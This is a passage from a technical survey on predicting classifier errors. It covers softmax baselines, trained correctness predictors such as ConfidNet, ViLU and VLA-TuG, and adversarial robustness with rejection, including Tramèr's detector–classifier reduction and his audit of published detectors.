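With the convolutional network, dropout improved the measure on ordinary images in all six collections, partly because it made the classifier more accurate. But with the vision transformer on shifted images from the biomedical collection, dropout made the measure worse, raising the area from 62.5 to 304.

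Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can worsen the softmax baseline. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 0.99999999 from 1. Confidence therefore rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit leads the others by about 17 or more. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers, so those answers could not be ranked against each other. Switching to 64 bits raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, a larger gain than most new confidence scores provide.

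### Confident failures

Some wrong answers have such high confidence that a system accepts them automatically. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for signs of these errors in the features. They observe that in a network with 768 features, the maximum softmax probability for a given picture responds to small changes in only one direction out of 768 and stays almost unchanged in the others. The same is true of any smooth single-number score, so the argument is weaker than it sounds. Shin and Kim present it only as a condition that a useful addition must meet.

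Another of their results explains why feature distances add so little. Comparing a picture with training images of its predicted class, rather than with the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined each distance with the maximum softmax probability, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The softmax probability already reflects most of what the network's features contain about the differences between classes, so a distance that measures those differences mostly repeats it.

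The CANARY method first removes the main directions of variation from the features. It then measures how unusual the remainder is compared with those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with the maximum softmax probability. The weight on the softmax probability ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the network.

They tested it against 19 other scores on corrupted pictures, naturally difficult photographs, and familiar objects rendered in other styles. The table gives the average AUROC for three of their five main networks.

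| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Maximum logit | 0.8016 | 0.8083 | 0.7854 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

CANARY matched or beat the softmax baseline on AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and lost only slightly in the other six. But its average gains in the table are only 0.0008 to 0.0088, and they were largest where the baseline was weakest. Shin and Kim were testing their own method, but their comparison of older methods is still useful, and it agrees with FD-Shifts. They acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the picture looks entirely typical of the wrong class. This is the same lookalike problem, measured in features instead of match scores.

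### Errors and unknown classes together

If softmax is better for detecting ordinary errors and other scores are better for detecting unknown classes, a system could use both kinds of score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose accepting an answer only if the input passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. They test on a mixture of known and unknown classes, and count an accepted answer as an error if the input belongs to an unknown class or the label is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues recommend a similar definition of failure.

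Their main measure is the best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds, where F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The best F1 with two scores can never be lower than with one of them alone, because the other score has no effect if its threshold accepts everything. A higher best F1 with two scores is therefore not in itself evidence for using both, and only the size of the gain is informative.

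For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability alone had an F1 of 67.4 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 57.0 when they were very different. Adding the best second score for each case raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. Li and colleagues' improved method for training the classifier helped more, raising the F1 of softmax alone to 70.7 and 61.4 and accuracy on known classes from 77.3% to 81.7%.

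One experiment is fairer because Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds before testing. They chose them using CIFAR-10 images as the unknown classes, then tested on handwritten digits.

| | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Familiarity score alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both scores | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores gave a small gain of 1.1 points over the better single score. The wrong thresholds reduced performance by 5.9 points, which supports Bendale and Boult's warning about setting thresholds for unknown classes.

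### Comparing models of different accuracy

Jaeger and colleagues object that extra errors can raise AUROC, which can happen even with the five answers scored earlier. The third and fifth most confident answers were wrong, and AUROC was 0.83. Suppose a worse classifier gives the same confidences but also gets the fourth answer wrong. Every right answer now ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC rises to 1. But selective risk is higher at 80% and 100% coverage and the same at lower coverage.

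Galil and colleagues reject an argument of this kind as artificial, because a real network's confidence would change along with its answer, and because a model that perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones has a valuable ability. They also point out that the classifier with the highest AUROC of their 523 was the fourth most accurate. These replies show that AUROC doesn't systematically favour bad classifiers, but it still isn't enough for choosing between two classifiers, because the user's losses also depend on the number of errors.

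The excess area, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the best achievable area, still depends on accuracy. Shin and Kim use it to compare networks of different accuracy, but Galil and colleagues give a counterexample with two models that can't rank at all. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess area of 0.318 and the one with 80% accuracy has 0.178, so the second appears to rank better. It is safer to compare selective risk at the coverage one needs.

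### When errors are rare

When a classifier makes few errors, most of the alarms from an error detector can be false. Suppose 1% of the classifier's answers are wrong, and the detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of every 10,000 answers, it flags 90 wrong ones and 990 right ones, so only 8.3% of its alarms are correct.

This isn't a poor detector by the standards of the benchmarks. Its AUROC is 0.90, higher than that of any of the 523 ImageNet classifiers. The same detector gives very different results for classifiers of different accuracy:

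| Answers that are wrong | Alarms that are correct | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

For the classifier with a 1% error rate, the detector makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, while calling every answer correct would make only 100. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.9% of the right answers and still catch 90% of the wrong ones. Improving the base classifier therefore makes useful verdicts harder to achieve, even if the detector ranks answers as well as before.

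The detector is still useful for abstention, where it reduces coverage by only 10.8 percentage points. It also saves work for a company that checks answers by hand, because about one in 12 flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in 100 of all answers.

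## Experiments with a second model trained to predict errors

A confidence score computed from the base classifier's outputs can't use information missing from those outputs, but a second model trained to predict correctness can. A developer runs the base classifier on labelled inputs, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the second model to predict the marks. The 2012 method that learned from the highest match scores trained its predictor this way. Later researchers did the same with neural networks, gave the predictor more information and trained it on thousands of examples. Most of their experiments measure how well the predictor ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

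### What the predictor sees and how it learns

The predictor can use the input, the base classifier's output scores, its hidden layers, or any combination of these. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, used only the input. Their predictor, ALERT, computes 14 general descriptions of a picture, such as its colours, textures and lines, and uses them to predict how well a vision system will do on it. It can reject a picture before the slower base system runs. They tried it on programs that label every pixel, locate the vanishing points of a room, or estimate how memorable a picture is. ALERT did better than chance, but when the base system had its own confidence score, that score was often better. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone.

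The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. If the predictor gives an answer a probability q of being right, the loss is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. With q = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one. The expected loss is lowest when q equals the true chance of being right, so minimizing it encourages calibration as well as good ranking. Other losses train the predictor only to rank right answers above wrong ones, or to estimate a quantity that tends to be low when the answer is wrong.

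### ConfidNet

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a network called ConfidNet to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.60 for hammerhead, 0.35 for great white and 0.05 for baseball. The target is 0.60 if the photograph shows a hammerhead and 0.35 if it shows a great white, but the maximum softmax probability is 0.60 in both cases. The target can't be calculated for a new photograph because its true class is unknown, so ConfidNet learns to predict it from labelled examples.

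A target above one half means that the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With three or more classes, a target below one half can belong to either a right or a wrong answer. A right answer with class probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 has a target of 0.36, while a wrong answer with a probability of 0.51 has a target of 0.49 if the true class has the remaining probability. A ConfidNet that predicted every target perfectly would therefore still rank some errors above some right answers.

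In another way, the target contains too much information. Someone who knew that the classifier gave the true class of the first photograph a probability of exactly 0.35 could find the class with that probability and correct the answer. Predicting the target exactly is therefore as hard as perfect classification (ties aside), which fits the old suspicion about judging answers. Approximate prediction is easier, because someone who knows the target is near zero can tell that a confident answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

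ConfidNet is a short stack of layers that reads the features computed by the classifier's convolutional layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues kept the classifier fixed so that its answers wouldn't change, and gave ConfidNet a separate copy of the feature layers to adjust. They also tried training it on labels marking each answer right or wrong, and on rankings. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which extends the method, reports that adding layers to ConfidNet did not change its performance. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) combines the same target as ConfidNet with a classifier that learns a distribution over class probabilities, and reports better failure prediction than earlier methods.

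Independent results have been less favourable, since networks trained to output their own confidence did not consistently beat softmax in the FD-Shifts benchmark.

### Reading the hidden layers

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, gave their predictor access to the whole network. They attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each of 17 layers of a network that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. Each probe estimates the class from its layer alone, and the predictor uses all the probes' outputs to estimate whether the network's final answer is right. The researchers repeated the experiment after replacing 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. The table gives AUROC on pictures with correct labels.

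| Confidence from | Clean training labels | 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Predictor using the final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Predictor using all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, the trained predictors did no better than the softmax baseline. The most informative features were the final layer's two highest probabilities, which the baseline already largely reflects. With wrong labels, the predictor relied mainly on layers 12 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last layer is the most exposed to the wrong labels, while the layers before it keep more reliable information.

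They also mixed in pictures from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never seen. They trained on noisy labels and chose a threshold that accepted 70% of the right answers. On ordinary pictures, 95% of the answers the predictor accepted were right, against 87% for softmax. On the mixture, these figures fell to about 71% and 54%. The predictor still did better than softmax, but about 29% of the answers it accepted were wrong, nearly six times the share that a company relying on the 95% figure would have expected.

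### Predicting how hard an input is

Wang and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, trained the classifier and the predictor together. Their predictor, HP-Net, is a full image network that gives each picture a hardness score between 0 and 1. Its target is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, which is one minus ConfidNet's target. The classifier's training weights each picture by its hardness score, so it concentrates on difficult pictures. Wang and Vasconcelos had trouble getting both networks to converge at once, so they updated them alternately.

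They compared HP-Net with softmax on the same VGG16 classifier. They set each threshold to reject a given share of the training pictures, then measured accuracy on the test pictures that passed. For ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the classifier's top five guesses.

| Training pictures rejected | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, softmax | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 80.8% | 83.0% |
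| Indoor scenes, HP-Net | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 80.7% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet, softmax | 91.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet, HP-Net | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 94.8% |

HP-Net helped when the system rejected few pictures, but the advantage disappeared at a rejection rate of 20% and reversed at 25%. Even the gains at lower rates are uncertain, because two thresholds that reject the same share of training pictures may reject different shares of test pictures.

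Wang and Vasconcelos also report that sharing layers between the classifier and HP-Net lowered the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, VGG16's top prediction was correct for 73.3% of pictures with a separate HP-Net and 70.9% with a shared one. Their conclusion that classifying and judging difficulty are fundamentally different tasks is too strong, since these figures measure the classifier and not the hardness scores. Accuracy may have dropped simply because the shared layers were trained on two conflicting losses at once, a problem ConfidNet avoids by leaving the classifier unchanged.

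### Too few errors to learn from

A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. If it gets 99.9% of 50,000 training pictures right, the predictor has only 50 errors to learn from, and many of those may be mislabelled pictures. The same network might be wrong on 10% of new pictures, mostly for other reasons. ConfidNet's target helps a little, because a right answer with a probability of 0.6 carries more information than the mark "right". But nearly all the targets are close to 1 on pictures the network has memorised.

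The simplest remedy is to keep some labelled data away from the classifier. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and used 10,000 for the predictor and 10,000 for tuning. At 90.4% accuracy, the classifier would make roughly 960 errors on the predictor's 10,000 pictures. But the same kind of network reaches 92.5% when it trains on all 50,000, so holding out data added about 210 errors on the 10,000 test pictures.

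Held-out pictures still come from the same source as the training data. A predictor that has learned the door camera's errors in summer may miss the errors the camera makes in fog. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, simulate such changes by dividing a data set in two by the value of one feature, then drawing the training data mostly from one part and the new data mostly from the other. Their predictor estimates each answer's chance of being right and averages these estimates to predict accuracy on a whole batch. A third model, trained on simulated changes in other data sets, estimates how far off that prediction will be. Across 15 data sets, its error margins were better than those of every baseline. The most useful evidence came from classifiers trained to tell the new data from the old. This method can warn a company that its predictor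 has become unreliable, but it doesn't improve the judgement of any single answer.

Another remedy is to create artificial errors for training. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this for networks that recognise actions from two sources, video frames and the motion between frames. They swap some of the features computed from one source with features from the other, which imitates a conflict between the two. If they swap half of the maximum number, the training label becomes half the true action and half an extra "outlier" class. The drawback is having to guess what real failures will look like, although the guess may not need to be very good. On one data set, HMDB51, for example, swapping features gave an AUROC of 92.0, while setting random features to zero gave 91.2.

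Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low confidence to unrelated pictures. It helps with unknown classes but, as Liu and colleagues explain, it also makes the confidences of ordinary pictures more similar, so right and wrong answers become harder to separate. A variant called OpenMix blends ordinary pictures with outliers instead. In their tests, it beat a plainly trained network's softmax on three of four data sets and did worse on the fourth. OpenMix also needs a large extra collection of outlier pictures.

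### Could the same effort have improved the classifier?

Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that if a model can learn to predict the base system's failures, the developer could presumably have used the same information to build a better base system. They reply that some base systems don't learn from data, and that when a program labels every pixel, there are so many possible outputs that knowing its answer is wrong hardly narrows down the right one. The predictor may also use features that don't fit into the base system, such as a measurement of the overall lighting when the base system labels small patches of a picture. Even with two possible answers, the predictor may learn only where the base system is unreliable. For example, a grey photograph makes any judgement about the colour red doubtful, but doesn't make the opposite judgement right.

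These replies show that a predictor can be useful, but the available experiments test only indirectly whether it is the best use of a given budget.

On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the trained predictor ranked answers no better than softmax, and holding out data lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. With 30% wrong labels, the predictor raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.88. But clean labels raised the softmax AUROC to 0.91 and accuracy from 77.4% to 90.4%, so a developer who is able to correct the labels would do better to correct them.

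Wang and Vasconcelos compared a weaker classifier that abstains with a stronger one that doesn't. ResNet50 had the true class among its top five for 92.8% of ImageNet pictures. By their account, VGG16 with HP-Net matched this by rejecting about 5% of the test pictures. But this system uses two VGG16 networks, each slower to run than ResNet50, and still leaves some pictures unanswered, so replacing VGG16 with ResNet50 was the better choice. Abstaining also helped ResNet50. When it rejected about 10% of pictures, its accuracy rose to 97% with HP-Net, compared with 95% for an ordinary ResNet50 with softmax.

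Liu and colleagues work only on the base classifier. Besides the synthetic errors, they add a training penalty whenever the combined answer is less confident than the answer from either source alone, because they found that pattern far more often among wrong answers. When in use, the system relies only on the classifier's maximum softmax probability, with no second model.

| Data set | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, new training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new training |
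|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.5 | 79.3 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| HAC | 89.3 | 91.5 | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 81.2% | 81.5% |

Both abilities improved on all four data sets, so better judgement doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though it sometimes does. With video and sound on HAC, AUROC rose from 86.3 to 89.7 but accuracy fell from 88.1% to 86.7%. The baselines did not include a separately trained predictor such as ConfidNet, so the results don't show which approach is better. For a developer who can retrain the classifier, though, this approach takes less computation to run than a separate predictor.

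### Vision-language models

Developers often can't retrain the classifier. One example is CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a hammerhead" and chooses the closest. It can do this for classes it wasn't trained to recognise, but it makes many mistakes, which gives the second model many errors to learn from. CLIP's built-in confidence is a softmax probability computed from the similarities between the picture and the phrases.

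In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict CLIP's errors from three inputs: the features of the picture, the features of the phrase CLIP chose, and a weighted mixture of the features of all the candidate phrases. They trained it on whether each of CLIP's answers was right or wrong, and gave errors more weight when they were rare. In a batch with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, each error counts 2.3 times as much as a right answer. The table gives AUROC. CC12M is a collection of captioned pictures, and CLIP has to pick the right caption for each picture from 1,024.

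| Data set | Built-in confidence | Predictors like ConfidNet | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| CC12M | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 |

ViLU beat the built-in confidence on all 13 classification data sets, whereas the older kind of predictor, which sees only the picture's features, often did worse than it. Most of the difference comes from telling the predictor which class CLIP chose, which raised the score on ImageNet from 78.7 with the picture alone to 88.8. Without that information, the predictor has to work out CLIP's answer before judging it. Training on right-or-wrong marks gave 88.6, against 84.8 when the predictor learned to estimate the classifier's loss. ConfidNet's target, the true class's probability, is a version of that loss, since the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

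ViLU had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled pictures of the classes in the test, while the built-in score used none. ViLU's inputs would allow it to learn to recognise the classes itself and check CLIP's answers that way. On ImageNet, it needed 2.5% of the training data, or about 30,000 pictures, to outperform the built-in confidence. The same pictures could have been used to train CLIP itself, but the main experiments do not include that comparison.

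A test on unfamiliar data supports this reading. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M alone and then applied it to 12 of the classification data sets. They measured the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, where lower is better and guessing gives 95%. ViLU averaged 68.6%, and the built-in confidence averaged 70.5%. When they trained ViLU separately on each data set, it averaged about 30% over all 13, so nearly all of its advantage came from training on the task at hand. Lafon and colleagues write that the transferred predictor beat the built-in confidence on all 12 data sets, but in their own figures it did worse on four, including photographs of cars (84.1% against 73.4%). The older kind of predictor transferred much worse, averaging 89.1%.

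### Robot policies

For a robot, an error is a failed task, and a useful predictor has to warn of the failure before it happens. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a predictor, VLA-TuG, for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It reads a hidden layer at every step and keeps a running summary of the episode. The robots succeeded at most of the standard simulated tasks, so the researchers had to add versions with obstructed views to collect enough failures.

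VLA-TuG learns only from the part of each failed episode before the failure. A predictor that also learns from later steps can do well in training by recognising, for example, a bowl already on the floor, which is no use as a warning. The other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection in one of the simulated benchmarks.

The table compares VLA-TuG with two alternatives. One tests whether the hidden features are closer to those of failed or successful training episodes. The other, STAC, needs no training and checks whether the robot's planned movements are consistent. The score is the average percentage of failures detected in time, taken across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20 at best.

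| New tasks tested | VLA-TuG, familiar / new | Feature distance, familiar / new | STAC, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out standard tasks | 75.1 / 47.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 | 33.8 / 36.4 |
| Held-out tasks in a larger set | 67.9 / 40.2 | 69.6 / 30.6 | 21.0 / 28.0 |
| Tasks needing a new skill | 67.8 / 39.0 | 71.2 / 15.9 | 24.6 / 21.5 |
| Held-out tasks on a real robot | 47.6 / 25.8 | 43.0 / 19.6 | not tested |

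Both trained methods got much worse on new tasks. Feature distance was the best of the three on familiar tasks in simulation, but it did worse than random alarms on new skills. VLA-TuG clearly beat the untrained check in all the simulated tests, so some of what it had learned about failure carried over. On the real robot, its score for new tasks was only slightly better than chance.

Podolinsky and colleagues also wanted to guarantee how well the predictor performs. The developer sets a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures to detect in time. A statistical procedure then looks for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, and returns none if the predictor isn't good enough. For most targets it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. When it returned a threshold, the predictor met both targets in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm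 target in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on how strict the target was, and the detection target in 57% to 90%. Like conformal prediction, the procedure assumes that new episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a new task breaks that assumption.

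## Tests under attack: rejecting manipulated inputs

An opponent deliberately searches for inputs on which a predictor fails, whereas the robot policies met new tasks by accident. Researchers therefore score defences by the worst case, so a single successful change to a photograph counts as a failure on that photograph. Most of their work concerns verdicts, since the system either answers or abstains.

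### Robust classifiers and robust detectors

An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to see, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation radius is the largest change the opponent may make. One common measure of the change's size, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the opponent raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps. Another measure, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

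A classifier is robust on a photograph at radius r if it gives the right answer for the original and for every altered version within r. A robust detector must also answer the original correctly, but on each altered version within r it may either answer correctly or abstain. The requirement to answer the original correctly rules out a detector that abstains on everything. For both kinds of system, robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which the system is robust.

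Detecting a manipulated input looks easier than classifying it correctly. If someone has altered a picture of employee 212, the detector only has to flag the picture, while the classifier still has to identify the person as employee 212.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that permission to abstain at most doubles the radius, if computing time doesn't matter. Given a detector that is robust at radius r, one can build a classifier that is robust at r/2. It handles each input as follows:

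1. Run the detector. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within r/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the detector's answer to that one.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the opponent has moved a photograph by at most r/2. Any answer the detector gives within r of the original is right, so if it answers in step 1, that answer is right. Otherwise, step 2 searches within r/2 of the altered picture for one the detector accepts. The search always finds one, because the original is itself within r/2 and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, whatever the search finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the original, so the detector's answer for it is also right.

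For example, suppose pictures lie on a line, with a photograph of employee 212 at 0 and r = 8. The detector answers "212" between −3 and 3 and abstains on everything else between −8 and 8. If the opponent moves the picture to 4, the classifier searches within 4 of it, from 0 to 8, and the only labelled inputs it can find are labelled "212". If the opponent moves the picture to 6, the search runs from 2 to 10 and might find an input at 9 that the detector labels "640". The guarantee therefore covers only moves of up to half of r.

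The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered photographs.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse turns a classifier that is robust at r/2 into a detector that is robust at r. The detector runs the classifier and abstains if any input within r/2 gets a different label.

Suppose the opponent moves a photograph by r and the classifier now gives the wrong name. The point halfway between the two pictures is within r/2 of each. The classifier labels it correctly, because it is so close to the original. The altered picture therefore has a differently labelled neighbour within r/2, and the detector abstains. (Tramèr states the theorem for any way of measuring distance, but this step needs a halfway point. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms both provide one.)

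Building a detector from a robust classifier can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The detector also abstains on an unaltered image if a neighbour within r/2 has a different label, so its accuracy on these images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. Robust classifiers are usually already less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design.

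Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets a mix of 1s and 0s and can tell something went wrong. The receiver corrects the message by picking the nearer codeword, which works only if noise flipped a single digit. In Tramèr's analogy, original photographs are the codewords and the opponent's changes are the noise.

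### Labelled examples and computing time

Both constructions add a test-time search to a trained system, so they need no further labelled examples. Robust detection and robust classification therefore have the same sample complexity, apart from the factor of two in the radius. If robust classification of some data provably needs a certain number of examples, robust detection at twice the radius needs at least as many.

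The constructions do not preserve running time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by up to 4 steps gives as many as 10²⁹³¹ candidates. A search need not try them all, but Tramèr considers the problem intractable for neural networks. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even where every robust classifier is slow. Proofs that robust classification is too slow for some artificial tasks don't rule out fast robust detection for those tasks.

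The theorem constrains the base classifier and its correctness predictor as a pair. Suppose a base classifier is right on 95% of original photographs, but an opponent can fool it on all of them. If a correctness predictor accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, even under attack, the pair would form a detector with 95% robust accuracy. By the reduction, the pair would then contain all the information needed for a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at half the radius. Ordinary correctness predictions don't provide this information when there are many classes, as the example of the visitors photographed in darkness showed. The pair does here because it must answer the original photographs, and the search can use those answers.

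### What 90% would imply

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two fictitious claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that Defence A, a classifier, has 90% robust accuracy at radius 4/255, and the second is that Defence B, which may abstain, has the same accuracy at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim immediately, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. But if a detector like B exists, then a slow classifier as good as A also exists, so the second claim deserves the same doubt.

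The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 8/255 rather than 4/255, so its newer records don't directly update the 79%. At 8/255, *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) put the best robust accuracy at about 67%. *Auto-ART* (2026) still treats 70.69%, from a 2023 model, as the state of the art. If results at 4/255 have improved by a similar amount, 90% would still be a remarkable claim.

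The same numbers show how much rejection could help. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 can be turned into a slow detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, twice the radius. The best classifiers of the time reached only about 67% at 8/255, about 12 percentage points lower.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Some of the original papers reported robust accuracy with rejection. For the others, he calculated a lower bound on it from three rates:

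robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors)

One detector for CIFAR-10, for example, rejected up to 20% of unaltered pictures and missed up to 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 radius of 4. Its classifier was wrong on 5% of unaltered pictures. Together, these error rates leave a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a radius of 2 exists. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that radius.

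The table shows a selection of his comparisons. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data and norm | Detector's radius | Robust accuracy implied by the published results | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
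| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a better robust classifier than any then available, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The margins vary widely, and 7% against 5% is hardly suspicious by itself. But one MNIST detector supposedly had at least 74% robust accuracy at a radius larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that radius, an attacker can often replace one digit with another.

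Tramèr's main explanation is that most researchers had tested only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the detector. Later re-evaluations broke many of these detectors. The reduction alone can't prove a claim false, because a detector might contain an undiscovered robust classifier. Tramèr chose the papers partly because their results were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

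Certified results don't depend on the strength of the attacks used in a test. Tramèr compared a certified detector with a certified classifier at half the radius. The detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. The detector had 32% at 16/255, and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. The close match suggests that with current methods, abstention about doubles the radius at which a model can reach a given robust accuracy, though the evidence comes from one pair of methods at two radii.

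### The cost of abstaining on small changes

Robust accuracy with rejection counts any abstention on an altered picture as a success, however small the change. It therefore misses attacks meant to make the classifier abstain, such as an attempt to lock employees out. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, using MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. When changes of up to 0.4 were allowed, a defence called CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection, and it abstained on only 1.82% of unaltered digits. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 could make it abstain.

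Chen and colleagues therefore require the right answer for changes up to a fraction α of the radius r, and permit abstention only beyond that. For two classes, they take an ordinary classifier and abstain on every input within δr of its decision boundary. They prove that the resulting error rate is no higher than the original classifier's robust error rate at the radius

max((α + δ)r, (1 − δ)r)

The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes this radius (1 + α)r/2. For r = 8/255, it gives:

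| Changes that require a right answer | Radius at which the classifier must be robust |
|---|---|
| none | 4/255 |
| up to 2/255 | 5/255 |
| up to 4/255 | 6/255 |
| up to 8/255 | 8/255 |

The first row is Tramèr's converse. Abstention helps less as fewer abstentions are permitted, and it doesn't help at all when the system must answer everything. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some simple data no system can do better than their bound. On CIFAR-10, their training method reduced a combined penalty for errors and unwanted abstentions by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. The method is a better defence, but it is still subject to the limits of the reduction.

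### Coupled rejection metrics

Pang and colleagues reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not somebody has altered them. Rejecting every altered input would discard correct answers, because a classifier trained on altered pictures (adversarial training) may still get more than half of an attacker's pictures right.

The method uses the same target as ConfidNet, the true class's probability. Right and wrong answers can both have targets below one half, so the method first abstains whenever the highest probability is at most one half. Among the remaining answers, the true class's probability is above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong.

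The true-class probability isn't available for a new input, so a small extra network estimates its ratio to the highest probability. That ratio is 1 when the answer is right. Multiplying the estimated ratio by the highest probability gives the "rectified confidence". The separation still holds if the estimated ratio is off by at most ξ/2 and the system abstains whenever the highest probability is at most 1/(2 − ξ).

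Suppose the ratio is off by at most 0.25, so ξ = 0.5 and the threshold is 2/3. A right answer with a probability of 0.70 has a rectified confidence of at least 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. If an answer with the same probability is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.30, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore separates the right answer from the wrong one.

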